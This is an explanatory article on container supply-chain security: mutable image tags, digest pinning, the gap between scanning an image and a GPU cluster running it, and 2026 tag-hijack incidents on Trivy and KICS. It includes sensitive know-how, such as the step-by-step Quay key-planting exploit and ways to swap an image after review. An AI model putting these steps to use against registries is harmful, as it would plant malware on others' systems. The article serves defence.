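# Mutable Image Tags, Digest Pinning and the Gap Between Checking a Container Image and Running It

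## Image names, registries and the path from review to a running GPU job

A container image is a packaged file system, with some settings, from which a computer starts an isolated process called a container. Organisations that train or serve AI models usually ship their software as images. One image holds the training code and compatible versions of the libraries it needs, and every machine in a job starts from that same image. Kubernetes, an open-source system, assigns containers to machines and starts them. A user submits a job description that names an image, and machines with free GPUs fetch that image and run it.

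Before letting an image run, many organisations have a colleague review it, scan it for known vulnerabilities or verify its cryptographic signature. The check and the fetch happen at different times, usually on different machines, and can be hours apart on a busy GPU cluster. If the job names its image by a tag, a human-readable label such as `v12` that can be moved from one image to another, the image that runs may not be the one that passed the check. A digest is a name computed from the image's content, so it always refers to the same image.

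### What an image contains

Most of an image's data is in its layers, which are archives of files. A node builds the container's file system by applying the layers in order, base layer first, to an empty directory. A separate configuration file holds settings such as the command to start and the environment variables. The manifest is a small document that lists the configuration file and every layer by digest.

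The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Manifest Specification*, the industry standard for manifests, includes an example that lists one configuration of 7,023 bytes and three layers of 32,654, 16,724 and 73,109 bytes. GPU training images are often several gigabytes, but their manifests have the same form and stay small. Because the manifest contains the digests of all the other parts, its own digest identifies the whole image. If one name covers several processor types, a separate document called the image index lists one manifest for each type.

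### What a registry does

A registry is a server that stores images and serves them by name. *How Container Registries Work*, a newsletter tutorial by Ivan on the Server Side, describes the core of a registry as a file store in which each file's address is its digest. To push (upload) an image, a client sends the layers and configuration first, then the manifest, which it files under a tag. To pull (download) an image, a client fetches the manifest and then the files it lists. A tag is only a pointer to a manifest, and one manifest can have several tags or none.

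To move a tag, someone builds a different image, gives it the tag name already in use, and pushes it with the ordinary push command. *Attack of the mutant tags!* (Iradier, 2020), an article for the security company Sysdig, illustrates this with a tag, `tag1`, that first points to a manifest whose digest begins `1ab50232` and, after the second push, to one whose digest begins `17b345ca`. The old manifest stays in the registry, and a client that knows its digest can still fetch it. A client that asks for `tag1` receives the new image, with no warning that the tag once pointed elsewhere.

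The registry protocol, which the Open Container Initiative also standardises, lets a client request a manifest only by tag or by digest. If the client uses a digest, it can hash the manifest it receives and compare the two values, as a later version of the Open Container Initiative standard recommends. If it uses a tag, it has no expected value to compare. In the standard's example, a container engine requests `library/ubuntu:latest` from an untrusted registry, receives a manifest, and then verifies each layer against that manifest. This catches a damaged or substituted layer, but it doesn't help if the registry sends a different manifest whose layers all match.

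### How to write an image name

*Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, a guide from the registry-tool project ORAS, divides a full image name into three parts: the registry, the repository (a named collection of images within the registry), and a tag or digest. In `registry.lab.example/train:v12`, the registry is `registry.lab.example`, the repository is `train` and the tag is `v12`. A tag follows a colon, while a digest follows an at sign and consists of the hash algorithm's name and the hash value. The rules for Kubernetes come from the project's reference page, *Images*. In the table, `sha256:4f9c…` stands for a full digest.

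| Written form | What decides which image a pull fetches |
|---|---|
| `registry.lab.example/train` | The tag `latest`, which Kubernetes assumes when the name has neither tag nor digest |
| `registry.lab.example/train:v12` | Whatever `v12` points to when the node's software looks it up |
| `registry.lab.example/train@sha256:4f9c…` | The digest |
| `registry.lab.example/train:v12@sha256:4f9c…` | The digest; the tag plays no part in the pull |

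The combined form in the last row lets people read the version while machines use the digest. But Kubernetes uses only the digest to pull the image, so the tag is in effect a comment. It may be out of date or have been wrong from the start, so a reviewer who reads only `v12` can't be sure which image will run.

A short image name leaves the registry and tag to defaults. Docker, the widely used container tool, expands `nginx` to `docker.io/library/nginx:latest`, and Kubernetes also assumes Docker's public registry when a name doesn't specify one. Operators can change this default on each node, in the configuration of the container runtime, the software that pulls, stores and starts images. Two nodes with different settings could therefore pull the same short name from different registries. The default tag is no safer because, as Iradier points out, `latest` is a convention, and it may be missing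 or point to a version three years old.

### From review to start

An image name passes through eight steps between the review and the running process. Several of these steps can independently resolve the tag, which means looking up the digest it points to at that moment.

1. Review or scan. A person or a scanner requests the image from the registry, downloads the manifest and layers, and inspects them. If the request used a tag, this is the first lookup.

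2. Submission. The user sends the job to the API server, the component that receives all requests to Kubernetes. The image name travels as text inside the pod template, the part of the job from which Kubernetes later creates pods. A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs: one or more containers on one node. Submission alone involves no lookup.

3. Admission. Before the API server stores the job, admission controllers can change or refuse it. Chainguard's *So you want to check image signatures in Kubernetes…?*, an article from a company that sells signature checking, notes that these controllers receive Kubernetes objects and no images. A controller that scans images or checks signatures must therefore find the name inside the template and contact the registry. This is the second possible lookup. Some controllers also replace the tag with the digest they found.

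4. Storage. The API server writes the job to the cluster's database, with the image name as admission left it. If the name still has only a tag, the database holds only a tag. Nothing contacts the registry.

5. Scheduling. Kubernetes creates pods from the template, and the scheduler chooses a node with enough free GPUs for each pod. The scheduler does not resolve the tag. Creating a pod is itself a request to the API server, however, so a controller that checks pods may resolve the tag again here.

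6. The kubelet's request. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node, reads the image name from the pod. Depending on the pull policy, which says whether the node must contact the registry, it either requests a pull or accepts an image already on the node under that name. Accepting a stored image also resolves the name, with the node's own disk as the source.

7. The runtime's pull. The container runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O, contacts the registry or a mirror of it. If the name has only a tag, the runtime resolves the tag to a digest. It then downloads the layers that the node lacks.

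8. Start. The runtime assembles the file system and starts the process. The choice of image is already final, so this step needs no lookup.

The lookups on the node determine what runs. An earlier lookup affects the outcome only if something writes its result into the job. Iradier likewise notes that Kubernetes resolves tags after scheduling the pod, and that resolving them before creating the pod would have avoided some of the trouble. Each node also handles pulls independently, according to the Kubernetes project, so a job can involve a separate final lookup on every node it uses.

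### Two lookups of one name

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition and then acts on the result, but someone else can change the condition in between.

The textbook case comes from Unix. A program with administrator rights is about to write to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It first checks whether the user may write to the path `file`, and the check passes. Before the program opens `file`, the user replaces it with a link to the system's password file. The program then follows the link and overwrites the passwords. The check was correct for the original file, but the program looked up the path again when it opened the file, and by then the path led to a different one.

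Container images have the same problem because two lookups of the same name can return different images. Chainguard describes an admission controller that resolves a tag, finds a valid signature for the resulting digest and admits the job, with no guarantee that the node will get the same digest for that tag. Iradier describes the equivalent failure for a vulnerability scanner. Both articles advertise products that address the problem, which is a reason to read their warnings with some care. However, the Kubernetes documentation also states that a tag is resolved when the image is pulled, and warns that moving a tag can leave some pods running old code and others running new code.

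The Unix attack needs precise timing, since the user must replace the file between two neighbouring operations of a running program. The container version allows more time. Iradier puts the time for an image scan alone at a few seconds to a few minutes, scheduling adds to that, and a job that waits for GPUs can extend the interval to hours. The scanner and the node can also get different results at the same moment if the scanner queries the main registry while the node queries a mirror or reads its own disk. The time-of-check gap therefore includes both the interval between the checked lookup and the node's lookup and any difference in the sources they use.

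In the Unix case, a programmer can open the file once and use that open file for both the check and the write. The equivalent for images is to resolve the tag to a digest once, check the image with that digest, and put the digest in the job. Any later lookup can then return only the image that was checked.

### A training job on 64 nodes

Suppose a laboratory keeps its images at `registry.lab.example`. At 09:00 its security team reviews `registry.lab.example/train:v12` and approves it. At 10:00 a researcher submits a training job that names this tag. An admission controller looks up the tag, finds nothing wrong with the image and admits the job. All the GPUs are busy, so the job waits. At 22:00 GPUs come free and the job starts on 64 nodes. Eight of these nodes hold an earlier build under the same tag, because they fetched `v12` before the review, when it pointed to that build.

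| Time | Event | Source of the answer for `v12` |
|---|---|---|
| Before 09:00 | Eight nodes fetch an earlier build | The registry, as it stood then |
| 09:00 | The security team reviews the image | The registry |
| 10:00 | The admission controller checks the job | The registry |
| 10:00 to 22:00 | The job waits | No lookup for this job |
| 22:00 | 56 nodes without a copy start the job | The registry or a mirror |
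| 22:00 | Eight nodes with an older copy start the job | Their own disks or the registry, depending on the pull policy |

Suppose first that nobody changes the tag after the review and that the nodes accept stored images. The 56 nodes without a copy then run the approved build, but the other eight run the earlier one, so a mismatch arises even though the tag didn't change all day.

Now suppose someone pushes a new build to `v12` at 15:00. The 56 nodes fetch a build that nobody reviewed, the other eight run the earlier build, and no node runs the approved build. In both cases the job's description gives the same image name, `registry.lab.example/train:v12`, for all 64 nodes. A stricter admission check at 10:00 would not have helped, because the controller examined the approved build and correctly accepted it.

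### Who moves the tag

The relevant attacker can push to the registry or controls a mirror from which the nodes fetch images. An attacker who can push to the registry may be an insider. Iradier describes a developer with direct access to the registry who changes the tag after the scan to plant a backdoor or leak confidential information. An outsider with stolen credentials for the build system could do the same. Neither needs an account on the cluster or a login on a node, because the cluster fetches the malicious image itself. The image then runs with the approved job's access, which for a training job may include the training data and the model's weights.

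An attacker who controls a mirror can send the nodes a different image without moving the tag in the main registry, so a reviewer who repeats the lookup there still finds the approved image. Neither this attacker nor one who moves the tag can, in practice, make a different manifest with the same digest. If a job names its image by digest and the runtime verifies what it receives, an attacker can still withhold the image but cannot replace it.

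Most moved tags probably involve no attacker. Docker's *Building best practices* describes how a publisher's tag `alpine:3.21` might point to version 3.21.1 of Alpine, a small Linux system, and three months later to 3.21.4. It calls this best practice because users who rebuild get the fixes automatically. In the laboratory, a colleague who fixes a bug at 15:00 and pushes the result as `v12` again causes the same mismatch that an attacker would. The new build may well be better than the approved one, but nobody has reviewed it, and the nodes that fetch it at 22:00 identify it only by its tag.

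## How a tag comes to point at a different image

The colleague who overwrites `v12` at 15:00 needs only permission to push to the repository `train`. The registry handles this as an ordinary upload, and an attacker with the same permission would send the same requests. In March and April 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to move tags on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, both times replacing a security scanner's image.

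### The request that moves a tag

At the end of a push, the client sends the manifest in an HTTP PUT request to an address that contains the repository and the tag, such as `/v2/train/manifests/v12`. The registry checks that the client's credential allows a push to `train`, stores the manifest under its digest, and records that digest as the value of `v12`, replacing any earlier value. The same request creates a new tag or moves an existing one, so someone who mistypes a version number can overwrite an old release's tag without warning.

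Clients that pulled `v12` earlier get no notice, and they can detect the change only if they kept the old digest.

Moving a tag doesn't require a new build. A client can download a manifest that is already in the repository and upload it again under another tag, which takes one small request and transfers no layers. Publishers do this to promote a tested image from a tag like `candidate` to `latest`. An attacker could do it to point a current tag back at an old image with a known vulnerability.

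One image often has several tags, and the client uploads the manifest once for each. *Docker Hub Immutable Tags* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a log in which BuildKit, Docker's build engine, pushed a release under one tag after another. If an upload fails partway through the series, some tags already point to the new image and the rest still point to the old one.

Push permission normally covers every tag in a repository. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone with push access can overwrite a tag. Unless the registry has a rule against it, anyone with a credential meant for publishing `v13` can also replace `v12`.

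### Routine moves

Publishers move some tags on purpose. Minor-version tags such as `alpine:3.21` move to a new image with each fix, and `latest` usually moves to the newest build. Mikhalev maintains a public image containing kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. Its publishing workflow runs after every change to the main branch, at every release, once a week and on demand. Runs from the main branch push `latest` and `edge`, so both tags move every week even if nobody edits the source. Publishers schedule rebuilds like this to pick up fixes in the base image.

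A rebuild usually produces a new digest even from identical source, because the files have new timestamps or the build downloads newer packages. Mikhalev's workflow built the same commit (a saved state of the source code) twice within minutes and produced two different digests. An operator who sees a changed digest knows that the image is different, but can't tell from the digest whether the cause is a timestamp, a security fix or malware.

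Users expect a full version tag such as `v2.1.20` to keep pointing to the same image and `latest` to change, but by default the registry allows both to be repointed. If an attacker repoints `latest`, the change is hard to spot among the routine ones. A change to a version tag is more suspicious, but only someone who recorded the tag's earlier digest would notice it.

### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, and many organisations run it from its public image, `aquasec/trivy`. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's build automation in late February and extracted an access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers used those. The times below come from Docker, except the time of the 22 March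 pushes, which comes from Aqua Security.

| Time (UTC) | Event in `aquasec/trivy` |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 18:24 | Attackers create the tag `0.69.4` and move `latest`, both to a malicious image |
| 19 March, 22:20 | Aqua Security deletes the image under `0.69.4` |
| 20 March, 03:26 | Attackers point `latest` at compromised content again |
| 22 March, about 16:00 | Attackers create `0.69.5` and `0.69.6`, and move `latest` again that day |
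| 23 March, 01:26 | Aqua Security deletes the images under `0.69.5` and `0.69.6` |
| 23 March, 15:43 | Docker quarantines the malicious content for investigation |

`latest` moved a second time about five hours after the first clean-up. An operator who read that the malicious image was gone and pulled `latest` the next morning could still have received malware. Docker does not say when this second move ended. On 22 March Burckhardt (2026), a researcher at the security company Socket, found `latest` pointing to the malicious `0.69.6`.

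Docker's account also contradicts itself on when the exposure ended. It gives the time as 01:36 UTC on 23 March, ten minutes after the last listed deletion. Elsewhere, Docker says the images were removed at around 08:00, which is also when it says it became aware of the second wave. The later time may refer to Docker's own follow-up with Aqua Security, but the post doesn't explain the gap of more than six hours. Operators can check whether a machine was affected without knowing the exact end time by searching for the three malicious digests, which Docker published.

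Docker Hub accepted these pushes because the attackers used Aqua Security's credentials, and Docker describes the pushes as indistinguishable from the company's normal activity. The malware was also hard to notice on the machines that ran it because, as Aqua Security reports, it started the real scanner alongside its own code, which collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets and tried to send them to the attackers. An organisation that used this image to check other images would have given the attackers access to the machine running the checks.

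On Docker Hub, `latest` was the only existing tag known to have moved. The malicious images' version numbers were new, and Burckhardt found no evidence that anyone had altered images up to `0.69.3`. So a user who named `0.69.3` was safe this time, even without a digest. Docker's emergency advice was to pin to `aquasec/trivy:0.69.3`, although anyone with push access could have moved that tag too. The post giving this advice also recommends digests for production.

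### KICS, April 2026

A month later, a version tag did move, this time for KICS, Checkmarx's open-source scanner that looks for security mistakes in configuration files, including Kubernetes ones. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* puts total pulls from the KICS Docker Hub repository at over five million. Checkmarx (2026) traces its own breach to the Trivy attack, which gave the attackers access to its source repositories on 19 March.

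Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that someone used valid Checkmarx credentials to push malicious images to `checkmarx/kics` on Docker Hub at about 12:35 UTC on 22 April. The push overwrote five existing tags and created two new ones, using three image indexes that each covered two processor types.

| Malicious index (start of digest) | Existing tags moved to it | New tags |
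|---|---|---|
| `2588a448` | `v2.1.20`, `alpine` | `v2.1.21` |
| `222e6bfe` | `v2.1.20-debian`, `debian` | `v2.1.21-debian` |
| `a0d9366f` | `latest` | None |

The attackers put the same malicious image under both `v2.1.20` and `v2.1.21`, so a user who distrusted the sudden release of `v2.1.21` and stayed on `v2.1.20` would still have pulled the malware. Like the malicious Trivy, the altered KICS still worked as a scanner, but it also encrypted the scan results and sent them to a server that the attackers controlled. Those results often include credentials and details of internal networks.

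Docker began a review within about half an hour, after a new image appeared in a repository it was monitoring. The upstream project had no matching release, and the image's build record pointed to a source repository that was one day old. All the evidence that distinguished this push from a routine one came from outside the tags. Docker then quarantined the repository and later restored it to the last good image, from 3 March. The restoration didn't reach caches and mirrors, where copies of the malicious images could remain.

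Checkmarx and Docker describe the overwritten tags differently. Checkmarx states that the malicious files "did not override previously published, known safe versions" and that customers on earlier versions were unaffected. But its list of malicious tags includes `v2.1.20`, which Docker counts among the five existing tags that the attackers overwrote. Checkmarx's statement may be true of the older images, which a client could still identify by digest, but it would falsely reassure a user who pulled `v2.1.20` by tag during the attack.

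Reports also disagree on how long the malicious images were available. A conference talk listed as WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes* puts this at 83 minutes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) gives the exposure on Docker Hub as 14:17:59 to 15:41:31 UTC, which is also 83 minutes. Checkmarx lists those same times for a different product, its GitHub Action, which customers use in automated builds. For the KICS image, it lists 12:31:35 to 12:59:46, or 28 minutes.

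The 83-minute exposure is almost certainly that of the GitHub Action. Docker's push time of about 12:35 and a review that started within half an hour both fit Checkmarx's window for the image. The SANS report also puts the push at about 12:35, nearly two hours before the start of the exposure it reports. Wiz's *Checkmarx KICS and Bitwarden CLI compromised in fresh supply chain attack* (2026) describes the images as taken down "as of approximately 1820 UTC", which may be when Wiz checked rather than when the images disappeared.

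Even 28 minutes was enough for an automated system to fetch the image. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that build automation at Bitwarden, a password-manager company, pulled `checkmarx/kics:latest` while it was malicious. That evening, a compromised version of Bitwarden's command-line tool appeared on npm, a public package registry, and users downloaded it about 334 times before it was removed. SANS places the pull in the 83-minute window, but if Checkmarx's times are right, the pull either happened earlier or came from a cached copy.

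### Flaws that let outsiders push

In both attacks, someone had first stolen a publisher's credentials. Three flaws disclosed in October and November 2026 could have given an attacker push rights without that theft.

The first, CVE-2026-105445, affected Docker Hub's personal access tokens, which are secrets that programs use in place of a password. Lechner (2026) explains in *Docker Hub Security Advisory* that Docker Hub can't move a repository between accounts, so users convert a personal account into an organisation and name another account as its owner. From 26 August 2024, the conversion also reassigned the old account's tokens to the new owner without changing the secrets. An attacker could create an account and a token, convert the account, and name a victim as owner without the victim's confirmation. The attacker still had the secret, and Docker Hub now accepted it as the victim's.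 Within the token's permissions, the attacker could pull, push or delete images in the victim's repositories and in organisations the victim could access.

Two outside researchers reported the flaw on 30 September 2026, and Docker fixed it within four hours. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (2026), Docker then examined all of the roughly 304,000 pushes made with a transferred token and found no evidence of exploitation. Every push went to a repository of the converted organisation or of its named owner. This alone is weak evidence against exploitation, since an attacker would also have pushed to the named owner's repositories. The stronger evidence is that in most cases both accounts belonged to the same person or team. Where Docker couldn't confirm this, it analysed the highest-risk public images without running them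 and found no malware. The result is more reassuring for prominent public images than for private ones.

The other two flaws were in Red Hat Quay, registry software that organisations can run on their own servers. The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw Lets Attackers Read and Overwrite All Private* (2026) describes both. Quay accepts a push if the client presents an access token signed with a key that Quay trusts. CVE-2026-123710 let an attacker add a key of their own to the trusted ones, in these steps:

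1. The attacker requests an anonymous access token from Quay, which signs it with a trusted key. The attacker can choose the token's audience, the field that states which service the token is for.
2. The attacker presents this token to Quay's key server and asks it to replace a key. The server checks the signature, issuer and audience, but not whether Quay issued the token for replacing keys.
3. Quay adds the attacker's key with no expiry date. The attacker can now sign tokens for any repository and overwrite any image in the registry.

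Quay allows anonymous access by default, and with that turned off, anyone with a valid account could do the same. The planted key keeps working after restarts and password changes until someone removes it. Internal registries are also exposed if untrusted clients can reach them, so a laboratory that hosts its own images on Quay can't rely on keeping the registry off the public internet.

Exploiting CVE-2026-110697 required an account that could create a namespace, the part of an image name that identifies its owner. Quay searched for a namespace's robot accounts, which automated systems use to log in, with a database pattern in which an underscore matches any single character. A user who created `team_ml` could therefore receive the robot accounts of `team1ml`, including their working tokens, and use those tokens to push images.

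Red Hat disclosed both Quay flaws in November 2026 and released corrected versions. It is unclear whether anyone exploited either flaw. Docker runs Docker Hub and could search one set of logs, but Quay's logs are spread across the organisations that run it. Red Hat advises operators to look for key changes with no expiry date and to remove any key they don't recognise. Unless they also install the fix, an attacker can plant another key.

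### How often tags move in Git

Tags can also be moved in Git, the system in which most developers store source code. A Git tag names a particular commit, and developers use it to mark a release. Someone with enough access can later point the tag at a different commit. Aqua Security reports that the Trivy attackers also did this, moving 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub Action for Trivy. They copied the original authors, dates and messages into the malicious commits so that the history looked normal.

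Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, measured how often Git tags change. They used Software Heritage, a public archive that takes repeated snapshots of source repositories. From 328.4 million repositories with at least two snapshots, they selected the 45.5 million Git repositories that had at least one tag. They then compared consecutive snapshots from 2016 to 2025. If a tag pointed to a different object in the later snapshot, they counted a move, and if it was missing, they counted a deletion. They also counted a move when a tag disappeared and later came back.

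They found 10.2 million changes in 188,713 repositories, or 0.41% of the repositories with tags. Deletions made up 94% of the changes, and the other 626,008 were moves. Of the moves, 68% altered the source files, and the rest changed only details such as a commit's date or the type of tag. Changes were more common in popular projects. On GitHub, the share of repositories with at least one changed tag rose from 0.02% among those with at most one star to 0.75% among those with more than 500.

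These counts are minimums because the archive misses any tag change that is reversed between two visits. A 28-minute change like the one to KICS would probably go unseen. The researchers also couldn't usually tell a correction from an attack. One clear attack in their data occurred on 14 March 2025, when 346 tags in a copy of a widely used GitHub Action all moved to the same malicious commit. Of those tags, 340 had been stable for at least 148 days, so long stability is weak evidence that a tag won't move.

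The 0.41% figure is a poor estimate for container images. A developer must force the update to replace a published Git tag, and Git's documentation advises against doing so. An ordinary push can move an image tag, and conventions such as `latest` depend on this. The share of image repositories with at least one moved tag is probably far higher, though most of those moves would be routine.

### Immutable tags

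Some registries let a repository's owner make all or selected tags immutable, so that they can't be moved once they exist. Mikhalev's repository on Docker Hub protects tags for version numbers, individual commits, and the kubectl version inside the image. When a push would have moved one of these tags, Docker Hub returned a message that the tag "cannot be updated due to immutability settings" and suggested using a different one.

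A rule against moving existing version tags would have given partial protection in the 2026 attacks. In the KICS repository, it would have blocked the pushes to `v2.1.20` and `v2.1.20-debian`, but the attackers could still have created `v2.1.21` and moved `latest`, `alpine` and `debian`, which publishers normally leave movable. It would have changed nothing for Trivy, because the attackers moved only `latest` and otherwise used new version numbers.

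The protection also depends on who can change the setting and who can delete tags. An attacker who takes over an account that manages the repository can turn the rule off before pushing. If a registry's rule blocks only overwriting, a user with permission to delete can remove the tag and push a different image under the same name. The tokens in the Docker Hub flaw could carry permission to delete as well as push, so such a rule might not have stopped someone who held one. Before relying on the setting, an operator can test it by deleting a protected tag in a spare repository and trying to create it again. It also helps if build systems' credentials can neither delete tags nor change settings.

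Immutability preserves whatever a tag points to when the rule takes effect, and that may be the wrong image. GitHub has a similar feature for software releases. After the Trivy attack, its website showed an "Immutable" badge next to Git tags that the attackers had already moved. Aqua Security suggests that the attackers may have published immutable releases after moving the tags, to lock in the malicious versions.

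Mikhalev's own release shows how the same thing can happen by accident. On 26 September 2026 the workflow built a commit from the main branch and published it under a tag for that commit, `sha-83be903`. Minutes later the release run built the same commit again, which produced a new digest. It pushed the new image under five tags, including the version numbers, and then tried to move `sha-83be903` to it. Docker Hub rejected the change, and the run stopped. The signature, build record and vulnerability scan were due after the push, so the workflow skipped them.

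By then the release was public, and anyone who pulled it received an image whose signature they couldn't check. The tag for the image's kubectl version was also immutable, so it permanently points to the unsigned build. Mikhalev first changed the workflow so that release runs no longer pushed the commit tag. Five weeks later the workflow published another unsigned image, this time without a tag conflict, because it still made images public before signing them. A safer order is to upload the image by digest alone, scan and sign it, and attach the public tags last. If any earlier step fails, the release tags stay unchanged.

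An attacker who controls the registry can change which image a tag delivers without switching off the immutability rule. The registry's software enforces the rule by checking each push against its records, so an attacker who can alter the software or the records can bypass the check. The attacker can also leave the records alone and serve a different manifest to selected clients, which a node that pulls by tag can't detect.

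## What a digest guarantees and what pinning costs

Pinning makes a moved tag harmless, even if an attacker runs the registry, as long as the node checks what it downloads. But one digest can cover several images, so pinning doesn't always determine which one will run. A pinned job also keeps its old image after the publisher has fixed a vulnerability in it.

### The chain of hashes

A digest comes from a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any sequence of bytes into a short value of fixed length. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* requires every implementation to support SHA-256. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long and appears in an image name as `sha256:` followed by 64 hexadecimal characters.

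The digest is calculated from the exact bytes of a document, regardless of their meaning. The two-byte document `{}` has a digest that begins `44136fa3`. Adding a space between the braces would make no difference to a program reading the document, but it would produce an unrelated digest. For this reason, the Open Container Initiative requires registries to store each manifest exactly as the client uploaded it, byte for byte. A registry that changed the spacing in a manifest would break every job pinned to it.

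A manifest refers to the configuration and to each layer with a short entry called a descriptor, which gives the file's type, size and digest. If someone changes one file in one layer, the layer's digest changes. The manifest must then contain a different value, so its own digest changes too. A node that starts from a trusted manifest digest can verify the whole image in four steps:

1. The container runtime requests the manifest by the digest in the pod.
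2. It hashes the bytes it receives and rejects them if the result differs from that digest.
3. It reads the sizes and digests of the configuration and layers from the verified manifest.
4. It downloads each file that it lacks, checks the size, hashes the content and compares the result with the manifest's value.

In step 2, the runtime has to check the download against the digest it already had, because a dishonest registry could send false content with a matching digest in the response header. An older Docker registry specification, in a copy distributed by openSUSE, warns clients not to trust that header over their own value. The current standard only recommends that clients check a manifest against the requested digest, so the guarantee holds only if the runtime does so. The check applies only to the download and can't detect files that someone alters on the node later.

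### What a hostile registry can still do

To replace a pinned image, an attacker needs a different manifest or layer with the same SHA-256 digest as the original. A brute-force search would take about 2^256 attempts. An attacker who builds both images can vary both until a harmless version and a malicious one share a digest, then submit the harmless one for review. That search takes about 2^128 attempts, which is still far beyond any computer.

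People lose most of this protection if they compare only the first few characters of a digest by eye. Eight hexadecimal characters contain only 32 bits, so an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts to match the start of an approved digest. One ordinary computer can make that many, since each attempt can consist of changing a free-text note in the manifest and hashing it again. Short prefixes are fine for referring to an image in conversation, but a program should compare all 64 characters.

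A registry or mirror can still withhold the image. It can report that the digest doesn't exist, send the layers very slowly, or delete the manifest, which makes requests fail for the digest and any tag that pointed to it. If it sends the wrong content, the node rejects it. In all these cases the container doesn't start unless the node already has a copy. If a training job needs all 64 of its nodes, one node without the image can keep the other 63 waiting.

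Registry operators can use the same power to protect users. After the KICS attack, Docker disabled the malicious digests on Docker Hub, so clients could no longer pull those images from there, even by digest.

### One digest for several images

A digest in a job often identifies an image index, which lists one manifest for each platform (a combination of operating system and processor type). The table shows this structure using the digests Docker published for the malicious KICS images. Each row gives one index and the two manifests it lists, with every digest cut to its first eight characters. `amd64` is the usual label for 64-bit x86 processors from Intel and AMD, and `arm64` is the label for 64-bit Arm processors.

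| Index | Manifest for `amd64` | Manifest for `arm64` |
|---|---|---|
| `2588a448` | `d186161a` | `415610a4` |
| `222e6bfe` | `a6871deb` | `ff7b0f11` |
| `a0d9366f` | `26e8e9c5` | `7391b531` |

An x86 node that pulled `checkmarx/kics:v2.1.20` during the attack received the index `2588a448`, found the entry for its platform, and requested the manifest `d186161a`. An Arm node received the same index and requested `415610a4`. Client code in Debian's *oci_index.go* chooses an entry, fetches its manifest, and rejects the manifest if its hash differs from the one in the index. The chain of hashes therefore extends through the index to the manifest, but two nodes can verify the same index digest and run different programs.

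An operator searching for affected machines should look for all nine digests, because one log may contain the index digest while another contains the platform manifest's digest.

*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports that 6,399,608 tags from the most-pulled repositories on Docker Hub led to 7,416,671 image digests, or about 1.16 per tag. Several tags can share an image, so this average doesn't show how many tags cover more than one platform.

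AI laboratories can end up with mixed clusters because NVIDIA sells GPU systems with its own Arm-based processor, Grace. Suppose that 48 of the laboratory's 64 nodes use x86 processors and 16 use Grace, and that `train:v12` points to an index with a manifest for each processor type. The security team's scanner runs on an x86 server, selects the `amd64` manifest, and finds no problem. The team approves the index digest, and the researcher pins the job to it. Moving the tag can no longer change what the job runs, and every node's hash checks succeed. But the 16 Grace nodes run the `arm64` image, which the scanner never checked.

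The two images can differ for innocent reasons, such as when a library has no prebuilt Arm package and the build compiles an older version from source. An attacker who controls only the machine that builds for Arm could also add malware to that image and leave the `amd64` one untouched. A scanner may read one manifest or all of them, depending on the tool and its settings. An operator can find out by checking whether the scan report lists a separate manifest digest for each platform.

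The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Index Specification* allows some less obvious mismatches between the image scanned and the image run. If two entries in an index suit the same node, the specification recommends that the client use the first but doesn't require it, so a scanner could examine the second while the node runs the first. An entry may also point to another index. A thorough scanner therefore has to follow every entry that a node in the cluster could select.

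### Which digest to sign, scan and approve

A scan report should give the digest of the platform manifest that the scanner read, because that digest determines the configuration and layers. If a report gives only the index digest, a reader can't tell which platforms the scanner covered.

A job that runs on both kinds of node has to use the index digest, because the image under the `amd64` manifest's digest would normally fail on the Grace nodes. The admission policy should accept the index only if every manifest the cluster's nodes could select has a passing report. On a cluster with one processor type, the job can use the platform manifest's digest directly, so the runtime doesn't have to select a manifest.

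One signature on the index digest covers every platform, because the index contains the hashes of all its manifests. But a checker that first selects a platform and then looks for a signature on that platform's manifest may not find one.

The mismatch comes from how registries attach signatures and reports to images. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) introduced a field called `subject`, which holds the digest that a signature or report belongs to. A client can then ask the registry for everything attached to that digest. Attaching a signature or report doesn't change the image's digest, because the reference is stored in the attachment. However, a request for the index digest doesn't return a report attached to the `amd64` manifest, or vice versa. A publisher can avoid this by signing both the index and its manifests, and an operator can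 avoid it by having the checker start from the same digest as the signer.

On registries without this feature, clients keep the list of attachments under an ordinary tag formed from the image's digest. Two clients that update the list at once can lose an entry, and anyone with push permission can overwrite it. An attacker could hide a signature this way but couldn't forge one. If the policy requires a valid signature, hiding it stops the job from starting. A policy that only blocks images with a bad scan report attached is much weaker, because an attacker could remove the report from the list and the image would pass.

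Operators can also copy the wrong hash into a policy. iximiuz Labs, a training site for container tools, explains that several tools show an "image ID" that is the digest of the configuration file. These include Podman, Docker before version 29, and `crictl`, a command for inspecting containers on a Kubernetes node. Each layer also has two hashes.

| Value | Bytes it covers |
|---|---|
| Index digest | The list of manifests for all platforms |
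| Manifest digest | The manifest for one platform |
| Image ID in the tools above | The configuration file for one platform |
| Layer digest | One layer as the registry stores it, usually compressed |
| DiffID | The same layer before compression |

All of these are SHA-256 values of the same length, so you can't tell a value's type by looking at it. Developers of Charliecloud, a container tool for supercomputers, had a lot of trouble with such mix-ups, according to a Supercontainers discussion page. When they made a mistake in a calculation, they got a wrong digest and no hint of where the mistake was. A policy that lists image IDs instead of the manifest digests it needs would reject the approved image, which is inconvenient but safe.

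### One document with two meanings

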